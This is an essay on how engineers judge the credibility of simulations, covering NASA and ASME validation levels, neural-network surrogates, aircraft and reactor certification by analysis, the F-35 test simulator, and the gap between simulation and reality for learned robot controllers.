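The levels for validation are the most important for the simulation-to-reality gap:

| Level | What agrees with the model | Conditions covered | Outputs that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | the real system in its operating environment | the whole range of operation | all |
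| 3 | the real system in a representative environment | a significant part of the range | all important ones |
| 2 | a representative system | some points within the range | at least some important ones |
| 1 | no measurements yet, but the concept is sound | | |
| 0 | insufficient evidence | | |

A model must meet every condition of a level to be graded at that level. Suppose engineers brake a real car on a dry test track at 10 to 25 m/s, and the predicted stopping distances agree with the measured ones. If they will use the model only for dry roads at those speeds, the tests support level 3. If they will also use it for motorways, rain and ice, the tests cover only a small part of the intended use, and the level drops to 2.

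According to NASA's handbook, a simulation of a spacecraft that has never flown can't score above level 3 for validation. The Shuttle's aerodynamic data book would probably have scored a 2 before the first flight, because it relied on wind tunnel tests of small models.

The levels don't specify an acceptable error, so each project sets its own. NASA's minimum condition for agreement is that the uncertainty ranges of the simulation and the measurement overlap. A less precise measurement makes this condition easier to meet, so a project that sets no stricter criterion can earn a high level from a poor experiment. ASME's comparison would have the same problem if engineers used it as a pass mark.

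### What the decision-maker has to be told

Analysts must give the decision-maker the best estimate, its uncertainty, the level for each factor and how far each level falls short of the project's own target. They may express the uncertainty as a number or in words, or state clearly that they have no estimate. NASA sets no minimum levels, so a model with low levels can comply as long as the team reports them. The report must also cover known defects, unexplained error messages, the findings of any reviews, the qualifications of the people involved and the risks of accepting the result. NASA recommends including dissenting technical opinions too.

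If analysts use a model outside its validation domain, they must attach a warning that states which limit they exceeded, by how much, and how this could affect the result. For Columbia, they would have had to tell managers prominently how far the foam was outside the range of Crater's tests. Such a warning might not have changed the outcome, but it would have been much harder to overlook than the last lines of a slide.

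### Medical devices

ASME adapted several of NASA's ideas in V&V 40, its 2018 standard for models of medical devices. *In silico trials*, a paper on simulation in the regulation of medical products, describes the procedure. Engineers start with a question of interest about the device, such as whether it is strong enough. They then write a context of use, which states what part the simulation will play in answering the question. Next they judge the model risk, which combines the simulation's influence on the answer with the harm a wrong answer could do. The higher the risk, the more demanding the verification and validation must be. *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* calls this matching of credibility to risk the framework's main principle.

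The review *Fluid-structure interaction simulation of mechanical aortic valves* applies the procedure to artificial heart valves. Engineers use the effective orifice area to judge whether a valve gives blood a large enough opening. Suppose this area must be at least 1.2 cm² and a simulation predicts 1.35 cm². If the simulation overestimates the area by 0.2 cm², the real area is 1.15 cm² and the valve is too narrow.

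At low influence, the company uses the simulation only to choose which prototypes to build, then measures each one on a bench that pumps fluid through it in pulses. The bench test reveals the narrow valve, and the company loses only the cost of a prototype. A rough comparison with one earlier valve might be enough evidence to trust the simulation for this use.

At high influence, the company submits the simulation in place of the bench test, so nothing else would catch an error before it affected a patient. The predicted margin is 0.15 cm², and the engineers have to show that the model's error is smaller than that. They would need a mesh refinement study and comparisons with bench measurements of similar valves, over the relevant sizes, heart rates and flows. The harm from a narrow valve doesn't depend on the simulation's influence.

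According to the review, simulation may fully replace the bench test of flow performance, but engineers will probably combine simulations with experiments to assess the risk of blood clots and damage to blood cells.

In November 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published guidance for medical device manufacturers on how to justify their simulations, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*. It recommends a risk-based framework that builds on ASME's standard, for models based on physics or biological mechanisms. It excludes standalone machine-learning models, according to MedTech Intelligence's *FDA Publishes Final Guidance on Assessing Credibility of CM&S in Device Submissions*.

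### When a neural network replaces the solver

Babula and colleagues describe a structural model of the James Webb Space Telescope that needed nearly six hours of computing to calculate how the telescope vibrates. The X-43A's engineers ran 1,600 random variations of their simulation. Running the Webb model that many times would take a single processor nearly 400 days.

Engineers can train a neural network, a program with many adjustable numbers, to imitate a slow simulation program, called the solver. They run the solver for perhaps a few hundred cases and adjust the network until its outputs match the solver's. The network can then produce results for new cases in a fraction of a second. NASA calls this kind of imitation a surrogate model.

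With N for the network's output, f_h for the solver's, f for the exact solution and y for what the physical system does, the earlier breakdown of a simulation's error gains a term:

N − y = (N − f_h) + (f_h − f) + (f − y)

The first bracket is the network's imitation error, and the last two are the solver's numerical error and, if the parameters are right, the model-form error. More training cases or a larger network usually reduce the imitation error, but not at a known rate, so engineers can't use Richardson extrapolation to estimate what remains. Even a perfect imitation would reproduce all the solver's errors, including its numerical error.

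Numerical verification can still apply to such a network. NASA's handbook considers a model verified if it meets its specification and engineers have measured all significant numerical errors and kept them within set limits. A surrogate's specification might require it to stay within 1% of the solver over a stated range of inputs. Engineers can check this by running the solver on cases not used in training. If 300 randomly chosen cases all pass, the share of failing inputs is at most about 1%, with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. This is much cheaper than 300 physical tests, but the result applies only to inputs chosen in the same way. A designer who uses the network to search for the lightest structure will tend to find inputs where the network's errors make a weak design look strong.

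A stricter check is possible if the network predicts the stress or flow at every point instead of one final number. Engineers can then put its prediction into the original equations and see how far it is from satisfying them. The small checking program that Dovelos proposed for solvers could in principle do this too, because its check doesn't depend on how the answer was produced.

Outside the training range, the network's output depends only on the shape of its fitted curve. Many networks consist of straight-line pieces, so past the last bend the output continues in a straight line. Suppose such a network learns the car's dry-road stopping distance at speeds up to 25 m/s, with a bend every 5 m/s at which it is exactly right. Within that range, its predictions are at most 0.4 m off, and any error is on the long, safe side. At 30 m/s, its prediction is 3 m too short. At 40 m/s, the car needs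 122 m and the network predicts 103 m. A thousand more checks below 25 m/s would make the network look accurate and slightly cautious, as Crater did in small tests. One run of the solver at 40 m/s would expose the error, provided somebody noticed that this speed was outside the training range.

NASA lets a team validate a surrogate against a more detailed model, as long as that model meets the conditions for the same level. This is sensible if the team also tracks how the errors add up, because a surrogate can agree with a model that agrees with measurements and still disagree with the measurements themselves. Suppose a measurement is 100, the detailed model gives 105 and the surrogate gives 110, each with an uncertainty of 3. The detailed model's range, 102 to 108, overlaps both the measurement's range, 97 to 103, and the surrogate's, 107 to 113, but the surrogate's range does not overlap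 the measurement's. A project that applied only NASA's minimum condition at each step could therefore validate a surrogate that disagrees with the physical system.

NASA added guidance on artificial intelligence to the February 2026 edition of the handbook. For machine-learning surrogates used in critical decisions, NASA applies the same credibility and risk assessments as for other models, and warns that surrogates bring additional risks. A surrogate inherits all the assumptions and limits of its solver and adds its own. Teams should document where the training data came from and how they designed and trained the network, then test it on independent data.

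The handbook describes the choice of training data as perhaps the most important part of the evidence. It suggests showing that the data include abnormal as well as normal conditions, that the network has not learned coincidental patterns, and that the data are not so clean that the network will fail on real, noisy inputs. It also calls for enough data to fit every parameter to the necessary confidence. That is hard to apply literally, because networks often have more parameters than training examples and many different sets of parameters can give nearly the same output, so testing the predictions is more practical.

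Some evidence may be impossible to get. For example, companies often publish a network's parameters but not its training data, and NASA acknowledges that this can make an evaluation "difficult or impossible".

### Do the grades measure accuracy?

Barna Szabó, an engineer whose company sells structural analysis software, argues that the NASA and ASME standards leave out what decision-makers most need to know, which is how accurate the predictions are for the quantities that matter. In his terms, reliability depends on this accuracy, while credibility depends on whether engineers carried out the right activities. He warns that complying with the standards can create "an illusion of trustworthiness". In one of his examples, a spacecraft's engineers must report every margin of safety to within 3%, and a chart of levels from 0 to 4 can't show whether they have done so.

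Szabó has a commercial interest here, since he also wants organisations to demand evidence of reliability from software suppliers, but the argument does not depend on that interest. Two projects could both earn level 3 for validation even if one accepts errors of 5% and the other accepts errors of 25%.

Babula and colleagues had already answered part of this objection. They wrote that the scale "does not purport to measure credibility" and that a decision-maker receives it along with the best estimate, its uncertainty and any caveats. Accuracy belongs in the uncertainty estimate, and the grades help a reader judge how far to believe that estimate. It can be badly wrong, as it was for O'Hagan's imaginary machine.

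This is a good answer when the report contains an error estimate. It is weaker when analysts take NASA's option of stating that they have none, because the decision-maker then has grades but no measure of accuracy. Szabó's approach is also limited, because he holds that predictions are reliable only within the range of conditions for which engineers have calibrated the model. In another of his examples, an officer must decide whether to destroy a damaged helicopter or have it flown 250 miles for repair. If nobody has tested similar damage, the officer may have to choose without a reliable probability of failure.

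The two approaches can be combined. *Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques* studies whether blood flowing through a narrow channel experiences enough shear stress to damage its cells. The authors propose comparing the simulation's error with its distance from the damaging level. If the simulation predicts 200 pascals and the experiment shows 230, the error of 30 hardly matters when damage starts at 600, but when damage starts at 220 the simulation wrongly puts the stress below the damaging level. They add that judging whether a model is validated well enough is often subjective, even after careful measurement of the uncertainties.

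Grading can involve a lot of judgement, as the Webb telescope's vibration model shows. Babula and colleagues scored the model as they expected it to stand just before launch. They used the 2008 version of the scale, which had eight factors and took the lowest factor score as the overall score. They gave validation a 3, which they called arguable. The telescope was too big for a vibration test in one piece, and engineers would test its main parts at room temperature although it works in extreme cold.

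The overall score was only 1.3 because of a low verification score. The team used a well-known commercial program but had not asked its maker for detailed test records. The same program earned a 4 for its history of successful use. NASA has since dropped the overall score and advises against combining factors.

Part of the verification score depended on who did the checking. A group at the NASA centre that managed the telescope was repeating the contractor's calculations, which counted as an internal review and earned a 2. If a group at another centre had done the same work, it would have earned a 4 and raised the verification score from 1.3 to 1.9. The difference is partly justified because independent reviewers are more likely to be unbiased, but the model's error would have been the same either way.

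Babula and colleagues could not say whether different graders would agree or whether high scores went with small errors, because no NASA project had yet used the scale. They reported that such scales were little used anywhere and that experts had not agreed on them. They also repeated a recommendation that NASA collect data on how well this one worked. NASA could do so by having two teams grade the same model separately before a launch, then comparing their scores with each other and with the error measured in flight.

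## When regulators accept analysis in place of a physical test

NASA usually grades simulations of its own spacecraft, but companies that build airliners or reactors have to convince an outside regulator, which decides when a calculation can replace a test the rules would otherwise require. That decision depends largely on what engineers can test. They can break an airliner's wing on purpose, but they don't break a power reactor's main coolant pipe to get the reactor licensed.

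### Proving that a wing is strong enough

An airliner's structure must carry its limit load, the greatest load expected in service, without harmful permanent bending. It must also carry its ultimate load, 1.5 times the limit load, without failing. If a wing's limit load is 2.5 g, or 2.5 times the load of level flight, its ultimate load is 3.75 g.

In the version in force in February 2026, section 25.307 of the US aviation rules, *Proof of structure*, allows a manufacturer to show an aircraft's strength by structural analysis only for the kind of structure on which "experience has shown this method to be reliable". In other cases, the manufacturer must test to loads high enough to verify how the structure behaves up to its limit and ultimate loads. Permission therefore depends on both the method and the structure. Thirty years of good results on aluminium wings would not by themselves justify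 using the same analysis program for a composite wing that carries its loads differently.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which enforces the rule, explains how to apply it in *Proof of Structure* (2014). The document sorts structures by how closely they resemble designs that engineers have already tested.

| Structure | Resemblance to tested designs | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New | significantly different design or materials, or behaviour that analysis has not predicted well | analysis and new tests to limit and ultimate load |
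| Similar new | comparable design and materials | analysis, earlier tests and a few new ones |
| Derivative | nearly identical design, materials and stress levels | analysis and earlier tests |

If a manufacturer makes an airliner heavier and thickens some parts to match, but keeps the same materials and layout, the original tests may be enough. Changing the spacing of the ribs inside the wing may require new tests. The FAA considers finite element models of complex modern structures reliable only after full-scale tests have validated them.

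Engineers build up this evidence in steps. *Challenge Problem Overview for the Certification by Analysis Uncertainty Quantification Discussion Group* (Bekemeyer, Geisbauer and colleagues, 2025) calls these steps a testing and analysis pyramid. At the bottom are coupons, small samples of material that engineers pull or crush until they break. Coupons are cheap enough to test in large numbers, so engineers can measure how much strength varies. Above them come details such as joints, then wing panels and ribs, then whole components such as a wing, and finally the full-scale airframe. A model can have every material strength right and still overestimate the load on one rib, and engineers would find this error only by testing a larger assembly.

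Testing alone is rarely practical, because the manufacturer must cover every critical loading condition and an ultimate-load test often bends the specimen permanently. The specimen may also be stronger than average, so if a metal part has no backup and the manufacturer relies on tests alone, the FAA accepts a test load of 1.15 times the ultimate load, or 172.5 tonnes for a part with an ultimate load of 150 tonnes.

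### The A380 wing

In February 2006 Airbus tested a complete A380 airframe in Toulouse, using jacks to bend the wings upwards. One wing broke between the engines when the tips had risen 7.4 m, at about 1.45 times the limit load. The required ultimate load was 1.5 times the limit load.

Alain Garcia, who led engineering at Airbus, argued that the finite element model was accurate because the wing broke within about 3% of the target, and by the usual standards of engineering models he was right. But Airbus had removed weight until the model predicted no margin above 1.5 times limit load, so overestimating the wing's strength by 3% was enough for it to fail. Boeing's 777 wing passed in 1995 when it broke at 1.54 times its limit load, about as far above the requirement as the Airbus wing was below it.

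Airbus added about 30 kg of reinforcement and did not break a second airframe. It used the model, corrected with the test results, to show that the wing was strong enough, and the aircraft received its certificates that December. The corrected model only had to predict the strength of a nearly identical wing at a load about 3% higher. The FAA's 2014 guidance takes the same approach to early failures. Whether the manufacturer must test again depends on how well it understands the failure and how far the test validates the analysis.

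### Certification by analysis

Certification by analysis means replacing some of the tests an aircraft needs for approval with calculations, while keeping the same level of safety. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) considers the term slightly confusing because it suggests that no testing is done.

The best-established example is the satellite antenna that airlines often add under a bulge on top of the fuselage. At high speed the bulge can cause shock waves or make the airflow separate, which may shake the tail. An airliner must be free of excessive vibration up to its demonstrated dive speed, which is higher than the maximum speed in normal service. Pilots check this on a new type by flying it to that speed. Bekemeyer and colleagues report that regulators have accepted airflow simulations for antennas on existing types since the early 2000s, including on the Airbus A330-200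 and Boeing 737-8.

A draft revision of the FAA's *Flight Test Guide for Certification of Transport Category Airplanes*, written after September 2025, sets out general conditions for accepting simulation in place of a physical test. The FAA must agree in advance on the test cases for validating the simulation, preferably from flights. The applicant compares predicted pressures and shock positions with measurements on a similar aircraft at speeds up to the dive speed. If a new antenna causes no shocks or separated flow, the applicant must also validate the program on a shape that does, because a program that never predicted shocks could still match measurements from an aircraft without them.

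Even when regulators accept analysis in place of a physical test, pilots should fly the modified aircraft to its normal maximum speed. Bekemeyer and colleagues use the example of a generic airliner with a normal maximum speed of Mach 0.89 and a dive limit of Mach 0.96. For that aircraft, simulation would replace flight tests only between those speeds.

Regulators rely on calculation to rule out flutter beyond the dive speed. Flutter is a vibration in which the air feeds energy into a wing or tail until it may break off. Large aeroplanes must be free of it up to 1.15 times their design dive speed, which is faster than test pilots fly them. *Aeroelastic certification with EASA* (Garcia, 2026), a set of slides by an EASA structures expert, describes the accepted method as analysis supported by tests. Engineers shake the aircraft on the ground to measure its natural vibrations and use the results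 to correct the model. In flight, pilots increase speed in small steps while engineers check that vibrations still die away at each one. Garcia calls the flight test the "last safety net" but considers it normally unreliable as the only evidence, at least for light aircraft.

NASA has encouraged wider use of analysis in certification. *A guide for aircraft certification by analysis* (Mauery et al., 2021), written for the agency, presents a 20-year vision. Progress on the rules has been slower. EASA proposed guidance on simulation for structural certification in *Modelling & Simulation* (2020), and its *Overview of planned, under development, and final Certification Memoranda* still listed the guidance as under comment review in December 2025. Garcia's slides place it among future developments.

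Bekemeyer and colleagues, from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), Boeing, Airbus and NASA, have set engineers the practice problem of predicting the loads on an antenna cover 3 m long and showing how confident they are in the answer. One of the 21 sources of uncertainty they list arises when engineers have measured a model's error on a simple bump in a wind tunnel but need to know its error for a bump on an aircraft. Participants are due to present results in January 2027. As of 2026, regulators accept analysis mainly for changes to approved aircraft, and no one has used it to replace the main tests of a new airliner.

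Stall is one of the main technical obstacles. An aircraft's lowest flying speed depends on the greatest lift coefficient its wing can reach:

V = √(2W/(ρ·S·C))

Here W is the weight, ρ the density of the air, S the wing area and C the maximum lift coefficient. Juan Alonso, a Stanford professor who co-wrote the NASA guide, told Aerospace America that the usual airflow method's predictions of C differ by 10 to 15% from those of a more detailed and accurate method. If the usual method gives a C that is 10% too high, the predicted speed is about 5% too low. The distance needed to reach a given speed grows roughly with the square of that speed, so an aircraft predicted to need 1,700 m of runway would actually need about 1,870 m.

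### Reactor accidents that nobody stages

Water under high pressure carries the heat out of most power reactors. If a large pipe breaks, much of the water turns to steam and escapes. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, and emergency pumps have to refill the reactor before the metal cladding around the fuel fails. Licence applicants use calculations to show that this cooling would work for breaks of different sizes and in different places.

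The US rule, 10 CFR 50.46, dates from 1974. It limits the calculated cladding temperature to 2,200 °F (1,204 °C), and it limits how much of the cladding may oxidise and how much hydrogen may form. Applicants can show that they meet these limits in two ways.

The older method uses deliberately pessimistic models. An appendix to the rule prescribes assumptions such as decay heat 20% above a 1971 standard. These are meant to make all the errors push the predicted temperature up, so nobody has to work out their size. But a pessimistic input does not always give a pessimistic answer. In a simulated accident with a small leak, assuming too much power makes the water boil harder, and the froth can then rise and cool fuel that would be dry in a real accident. For a similar reason, Orion's heat shield passed harsh ground tests but cracked in milder flight.

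The second way, which the regulator added in 1988, uses realistic models with quantified uncertainty. The applicant must compare the model with experiments, estimate the uncertainty and show a high probability, in practice usually 95%, of staying within the limits. Engineers often run a Monte Carlo analysis and take the highest temperature from all the runs. By the formula behind the rule of three, 59 runs are enough for 95% confidence that this temperature exceeds at least 95% of those the model could produce. Checking three limits at once takes 124 runs.

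This calculation reflects only the model and the ranges engineers chose, and those ranges may be too narrow, as some were for the X-43A. Physical evidence for a reactor model therefore has to come from experiments on smaller systems and full-size parts.

Small-scale experiments distort some effects. Japan's Large Scale Test Facility reproduces a reactor's cooling system at full height but 1/48 of the volume, so its vessel is about seven times narrower (√48), and each litre of water touches about seven times as much metal wall. During a leak, the hot walls heat the water, and this effect is much stronger in the small system unless engineers correct for it.

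In tests at Idaho in 1970 and 1971, on a very small system called Semiscale, steam carried most of the emergency water out through the break before it reached the core. This result helped start the dispute that led to the 1974 rule. From 1978, researchers at Idaho ran coolant-loss tests in LOFT, a working reactor with about one-sixtieth the power of a commercial one. The cladding stayed cooler than expected because water rewetted it early, although researchers debated how much the temperature sensors fixed to the rods had helped cool them. In the 1980s, German engineers built a full-size reactor vessel without nuclear fuel at Mannheim. Steam still swept water out near the broken pipe, but water ran down the far side of the vessel and reached the bottom, which showed that the small tests had exaggerated the problem.

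These experiments support the physics in the models, but they cannot show whether engineers have analysed the right accident. Before 1979 regulators had concentrated on large breaks. At Three Mile Island that year, coolant escaped through a small valve that had stuck open. The operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

### A simulator for the F-35

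Fighter aircraft raise a different problem, because testing them properly requires realistic enemy forces. The US military couldn't assemble enough modern air defences and hostile aircraft on a test range to reproduce a major war. The Pentagon's test office therefore required part of the F-35's operational testing, in which ordinary military pilots use the aircraft as they would in combat, to take place in a simulator.

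Lockheed Martin, which makes the F-35, had been developing a simulator for testing the aircraft, but the programme dropped it in 2015 and the Navy took over the work. The Navy's simulator, the Joint Simulation Environment at Patuxent River in Maryland, puts pilots in cockpits that run F-35 software against simulated threats. Operational testing began in December 2018, and the decision on full production was due about a year later, but the simulator was not ready. Pilots finished its 64 scored trials in September 2023, and the Pentagon approved full production in March 2024, when Lockheed Martin had already delivered nearly 1,000 aircraft.

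The decision had to wait because US law bars a major weapon from full production until it has completed operational testing, and an assessment based only on simulation does not count as such testing (National Research Council, *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition*, 1998). The simulator therefore supplemented real flights but could not replace them all.

The flights also provided data for validating the simulator. Engineers can recreate a real flight in the simulator and compare what the sensors detect and how the aircraft performs. They cannot do this for the battles that made the simulator necessary, because those have never taken place on a range. The simulated enemy also depends on intelligence about foreign weapons, which may be wrong. The detailed results are classified, so outsiders cannot judge how closely the simulator matched the flights.

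The test office also reported, from the records of real aircraft, that the F-35 fleet's reliability and availability remained below what the services wanted. Simulations are poor at predicting reliability, and the National Research Council gives an example of why. The launch unit of the Javelin anti-tank missile ran for 482 hours between serious failures in a qualification test without soldiers, 78 hours in a test with limited handling by troops, and 32 hours when troops handled it as they normally would. A simulation based on the first test would have overestimated the time between serious failures in normal use by a factor of 15.

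The council's panel also found that a simulator of damage to tanks had been weakly validated. The Air Force checked whether the simulator had rated the parts damaged by a weapon as likely to be damaged. It did not check the undamaged parts, so a simulator that predicted damage to everything would have scored well. The FAA's demand for a validation case with shocks guards against the opposite mistake of testing a simulator only where the effect is absent.

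### How many tests could analysis replace?

Supporters of certification by analysis point first to time and money. According to Alonso, a manufacturer typically needs 12 to 18 months to fly all the manoeuvres required for certification. Rob Gregg, Boeing's chief aerodynamicist for airliners, thought analysis could eventually replace half of the test conditions. He also wanted to use it for combinations of failures too difficult or dangerous for a test pilot. In a panel at the ILA Berlin air show, reported by Aviation Week, Fischer of DLR said that physical tests quickly become expensive, so companies leave out ideas that seem risky.

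Flight tests can also be fatal. In April 2011 a Gulfstream G650 business jet crashed in New Mexico during a take-off test with one engine at idle, killing all four people on board. US investigators concluded that Gulfstream could have discovered from a simulation or a physics-based analysis that its target take-off speed was too low to achieve safely. The accident is a strong argument for simulating a dangerous test before flying it, but a weaker one for cancelling the test, because the wing stalled and simulations are least accurate in a stall.

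Szabó, the software maker who wants simulations to report their errors, thinks the industry is not ready. He cites the F-35, which Lockheed Martin began producing while tests were still under way. In 2011 Vice Admiral David Venlet, who ran the programme, said that fatigue tests and analysis had found so many potential cracks that production should slow down. General Norton Schwartz, then head of the Air Force, called the belief that the aircraft would be nearly perfect on its first flight "foolishness". Szabó blames outdated software and managers who failed to demand error estimates. The evidence fits equally well with the simpler explanation that the Pentagon bought aircraft before the tests were finished. Either way, engineers needed physical tests to find cracks they had not designed out.

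Willem Doeland of EASA said that the need for tests grows "the further you move away from where you are comfortable", and that deciding when a test is needed takes engineering judgement. EASA sees a safety benefit in analysis because engineers can examine many more conditions than they could test. But it warns that modern software is "deceivingly simple to use", and advises companies to withhold the validation measurements from analysts until they have made their predictions.

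The hardest part of the dispute is the standard of comparison. Analysis must give the same level of safety as testing, but Bekemeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the present certification process contains many uncertainties that nobody has quantified. The main evidence for that process is decades of safe aircraft. A simulation with a stated error of 3% might be better evidence than a single flight test on a calm day, but it has no such record and can't gain one until regulators accept it. To measure a model's error properly, manufacturers may also need to repeat tests and measure more carefully, so the first aircraft certified this way could need more testing than usual.

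### What the accepted cases have in common

In each of the accepted cases, engineers skip one test and keep others.

| Case | What nobody tests | Physical evidence that remains | Protection against remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavier version of an approved wing | its breaking load | tests of the original wing | small changes, and a load factor of 1.5 |
| Antenna on an approved airliner | flight to the dive speed | measurements of similar shapes, and flight to normal maximum speed | validation cases agreed in advance |
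| Break in a reactor's coolant pipe | the accident at full scale | scaled experiments and full-size parts | pessimistic models, or limits met with about 95% probability |
| F-35 against dense air defences | the battle | flights on test ranges | a legal ban on relying on simulation alone |

The physical evidence behind an analysis has to include the phenomenon that matters, such as a shock wave, a breaking wing or steam blowing water out of a vessel. This is stricter than requiring a good average match. Crater's record came from small impacts, none of which resembled a large block hitting a wing panel. The remaining safety margin also has to be larger than the plausible error. The A380's model was accurate to about 3%, which would have been ample with a 10% margin but was not enough without one.

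The distance between tested and untested conditions varies widely between cases. It is smallest for the heavier wing and the antenna, where a mistake would probably show up in later flights. It is larger for reactors, where a mistake might stay hidden until an accident, so the regulator asks for more margin. Operators pay for realistic analysis because a pessimistic calculation can limit the power at which a plant may run. The realistic method lets some of them produce more electricity, but it requires them to know much more about their model's errors.

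## Learned controllers trained and tested in simulation

Engineers who analyse a wing or a reactor settle the design before they simulate it. A learned controller, which is control software that gets its behaviour from training instead of written rules, is often trained in a simulator. An error in the simulator can then affect both how the controller behaves and the evidence about that behaviour.

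In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a program tries actions, scores the results and adjusts the controller to make high-scoring actions more likely. This can take millions of attempts, and many of the early ones end in falls or crashes. Researchers therefore usually train controllers in simulation, where a computer can run thousands of copies of a robot at once.

### How training exploits the simulator's errors

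Suppose a training program gives the car's controller a higher score the later it brakes for an obstacle, provided that it stops in time. In a simulator with a friction coefficient of 0.8 and a delay of 0.5 s, the highest-scoring controller starts braking from 20 m/s when the obstacle is 35.5 m away, and training pushes the controller towards exactly that distance. If the real friction coefficient is 0.75, the car needs 37.2 m and hits the obstacle at about 5 m/s. A hand-written braking rule that added a 5 m margin to the simulated distance would still have stopped the car in time.

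A simulator that is right on average can still overrate the controller that training selects. Suppose 1,000 candidate controllers each succeed 70% of the time in reality, and the simulator misjudges each one by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The highest of 1,000 such errors is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the average, so the controller that looks best scores about 86% in simulation. Engineers who checked the simulator on 100 controllers picked at random would find an average error near zero, because the overestimate comes from training selecting the highest scorer.

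In *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019), a small wheeled robot had to drive to a given point in a room and stop within 20 cm of it. In Habitat, a simulator that researchers had used for a public competition, a robot that hit a wall could slide along it. Controllers learned to use this to take shortcuts through places where a robot could not go. The real robot stops when it touches a wall.

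To measure the effect, the researchers scanned a laboratory in 3D and ran nine controllers both in the room and in its simulated copy. The correlation between real and simulated success rates was only 0.18, so the simulated ranking was nearly useless for predicting the real one. Changing a few of the simulator's settings raised the correlation to 0.844, but those settings were chosen because they gave a high correlation, so the increase partly reflects tuning. A fairer test would use controllers that were not used to choose the settings.

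Searching for a good design has the same effect as training. In *RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026), AI agents designed small robots from construction-kit parts to cross obstacles such as steps, gaps and a rope. Fifteen designs passed in a simulator based on public data about the parts. People built all fifteen, and none crossed its real obstacle in 44 total tries. Tyres gripped less than in the simulator, gears lifted out of mesh, and a friction pin held 4.5 N·mm of torque instead of 24.5.

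An AI agent then corrected the simulator, using videos of the failures and bench measurements it had requested. Of the new designs that passed in the corrected simulator, 66% worked when built, ranging from 77% on the easiest obstacles to 42% on the hardest. One likely reason is that a hard obstacle leaves less margin, so a smaller simulator error can cause a failure. The builders tested only designs that had passed, so the study provides little evidence about working designs that the simulator rejected.

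When researchers train and test a controller in the same simulator, the results don't reveal the gap between simulation and reality. *RoboLab* (2026), a set of simulated tests for robot arms, avoids this by using the simulator only to test controllers that were trained on real data.

### Domain randomisation

In domain randomisation, researchers vary the simulator during training so that the controller cannot rely on any one version of it. They list the quantities they are unsure of and give each a range. These may be physical, such as friction, mass and delay, or visual, such as colours, lighting and camera position. At the start of each simulated attempt, the program draws a new value for every quantity, without giving the values to the controller as input. It then scores the attempt and adjusts the controller to improve its average score over all the draws.

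Like the Monte Carlo analysis of the X-43A, the method varies the parameters, but it does so to shape the design rather than to test a finished one. Suppose training varies the car's friction between 0.6 and 0.9 and the delay between 0.4 and 0.6 s, with a very heavy penalty for any collision. In the worst combination, the car needs 46 m to stop, so the controller learns to start braking at about that distance. On the road with a friction of 0.75, it now stops almost 9 m short of the obstacle. However, it also brakes early on good roads. A controller with a memory can do better, because it can estimate the friction from the car's first response to the brakes and adjust.

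Early results were encouraging. Antonova and Cruciani trained a robot to pivot an object, a task that depends on friction (*Unlocking the Potential of Simulators*, 2017). A simple simulator with random variation produced better controllers for the real robot than far more detailed simulators. Tobin, Fong and colleagues trained a network on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 cm (*Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World*, 2017).

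*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (OpenAI, 2018) describes a robot hand trained in simulation to turn a block to one requested position after another. When the simulation was randomised during training, the real hand typically managed 13 turns in a row before failing, compared with zero without randomisation. The randomised controller managed 50 in simulation, the most the test allowed, so a large gap remained.

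Randomisation covers only quantities that someone has put in the simulator, and only over the chosen range. The car that brakes 46 m from the obstacle still fails on ice. It also fails when towing the unbraked trailer, because it then needs about 48 m to stop, even on a dry road with a friction of 0.8, which is in the middle of the trained range. Very wide ranges may make a controller too cautious to be useful, because it must cope with every condition in them.

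The ranges used in randomised simulations reflect what engineers were unsure of, not how often each condition occurs, so the success rate over those runs does not predict real success. Nehme and colleagues required redesigned robots to pass at least three of five simulations with randomly varied parameters. Seventeen redesigns did, but four of them failed on the real course.

### The same controllers in simulation and on a robot

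In 2025 and 2026 several research groups ran the same controllers in simulation and on hardware, with objects in matching positions, and compared each controller's success rates. Many of these controllers learned from recordings of people operating robots, so they could not exploit the simulator during training.

Besides the correlation, researchers often report the mean maximum rank violation, which measures how badly a simulator misorders controllers. For each controller, they find the others that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it and take the largest gap in real performance between it and any of them. The measure is the average of these gaps over all controllers. For example, if three controllers have real success rates of 70%, 60% and 30% and simulated rates of 50%, 55% and 20%, the simulator has swapped the top two. Those two have violations of 10 points each, the third has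 0, and the average is 6.7 points.

The largest of these comparisons, Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), ran more than 1,600 real trials of eight controllers on a two-armed robot. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared six controllers, each over the same 90 sessions. *DREAM* (2026) ran three types of controller on two tasks, and *WorldComposer* (2026) ran four on three tasks. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) used 20 matched starting positions for each of four tasks. *SO-101 Bench* (2026) tested controllers on a small robot arm.

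| Study | Correlation of success rates | Simulated success compared with real |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's Veo study | strong | lower |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 0.983 | close |
| *DREAM* | 0.98 and 0.99 | 7 to 14 points lower, equal in one case |
| *WorldComposer* | 0.91 | close |
| *Interactive World Simulator* | strong | slightly higher |
| *SO-101 Bench* | ranking mostly preserved | 9 to 31 points higher |

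These simulators rank controllers well, which helps a development team choose which of twenty versions to try on the robot. But simulated and real success rates can be highly correlated and still far apart. If four controllers succeed 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the time in reality and 40, 60, 80 and 100% in simulation, the correlation is perfect, but every simulated figure is 20 percentage points too high.

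The direction of the gap also varies. *SO-101 Bench* recommends treating simulated success as an upper limit on real success, which fits its own results, but in the DREAM and Veo studies simulated success was lower than real success. So engineers can't assume that a new simulator will overestimate or underestimate real success until they have checked it against a robot.

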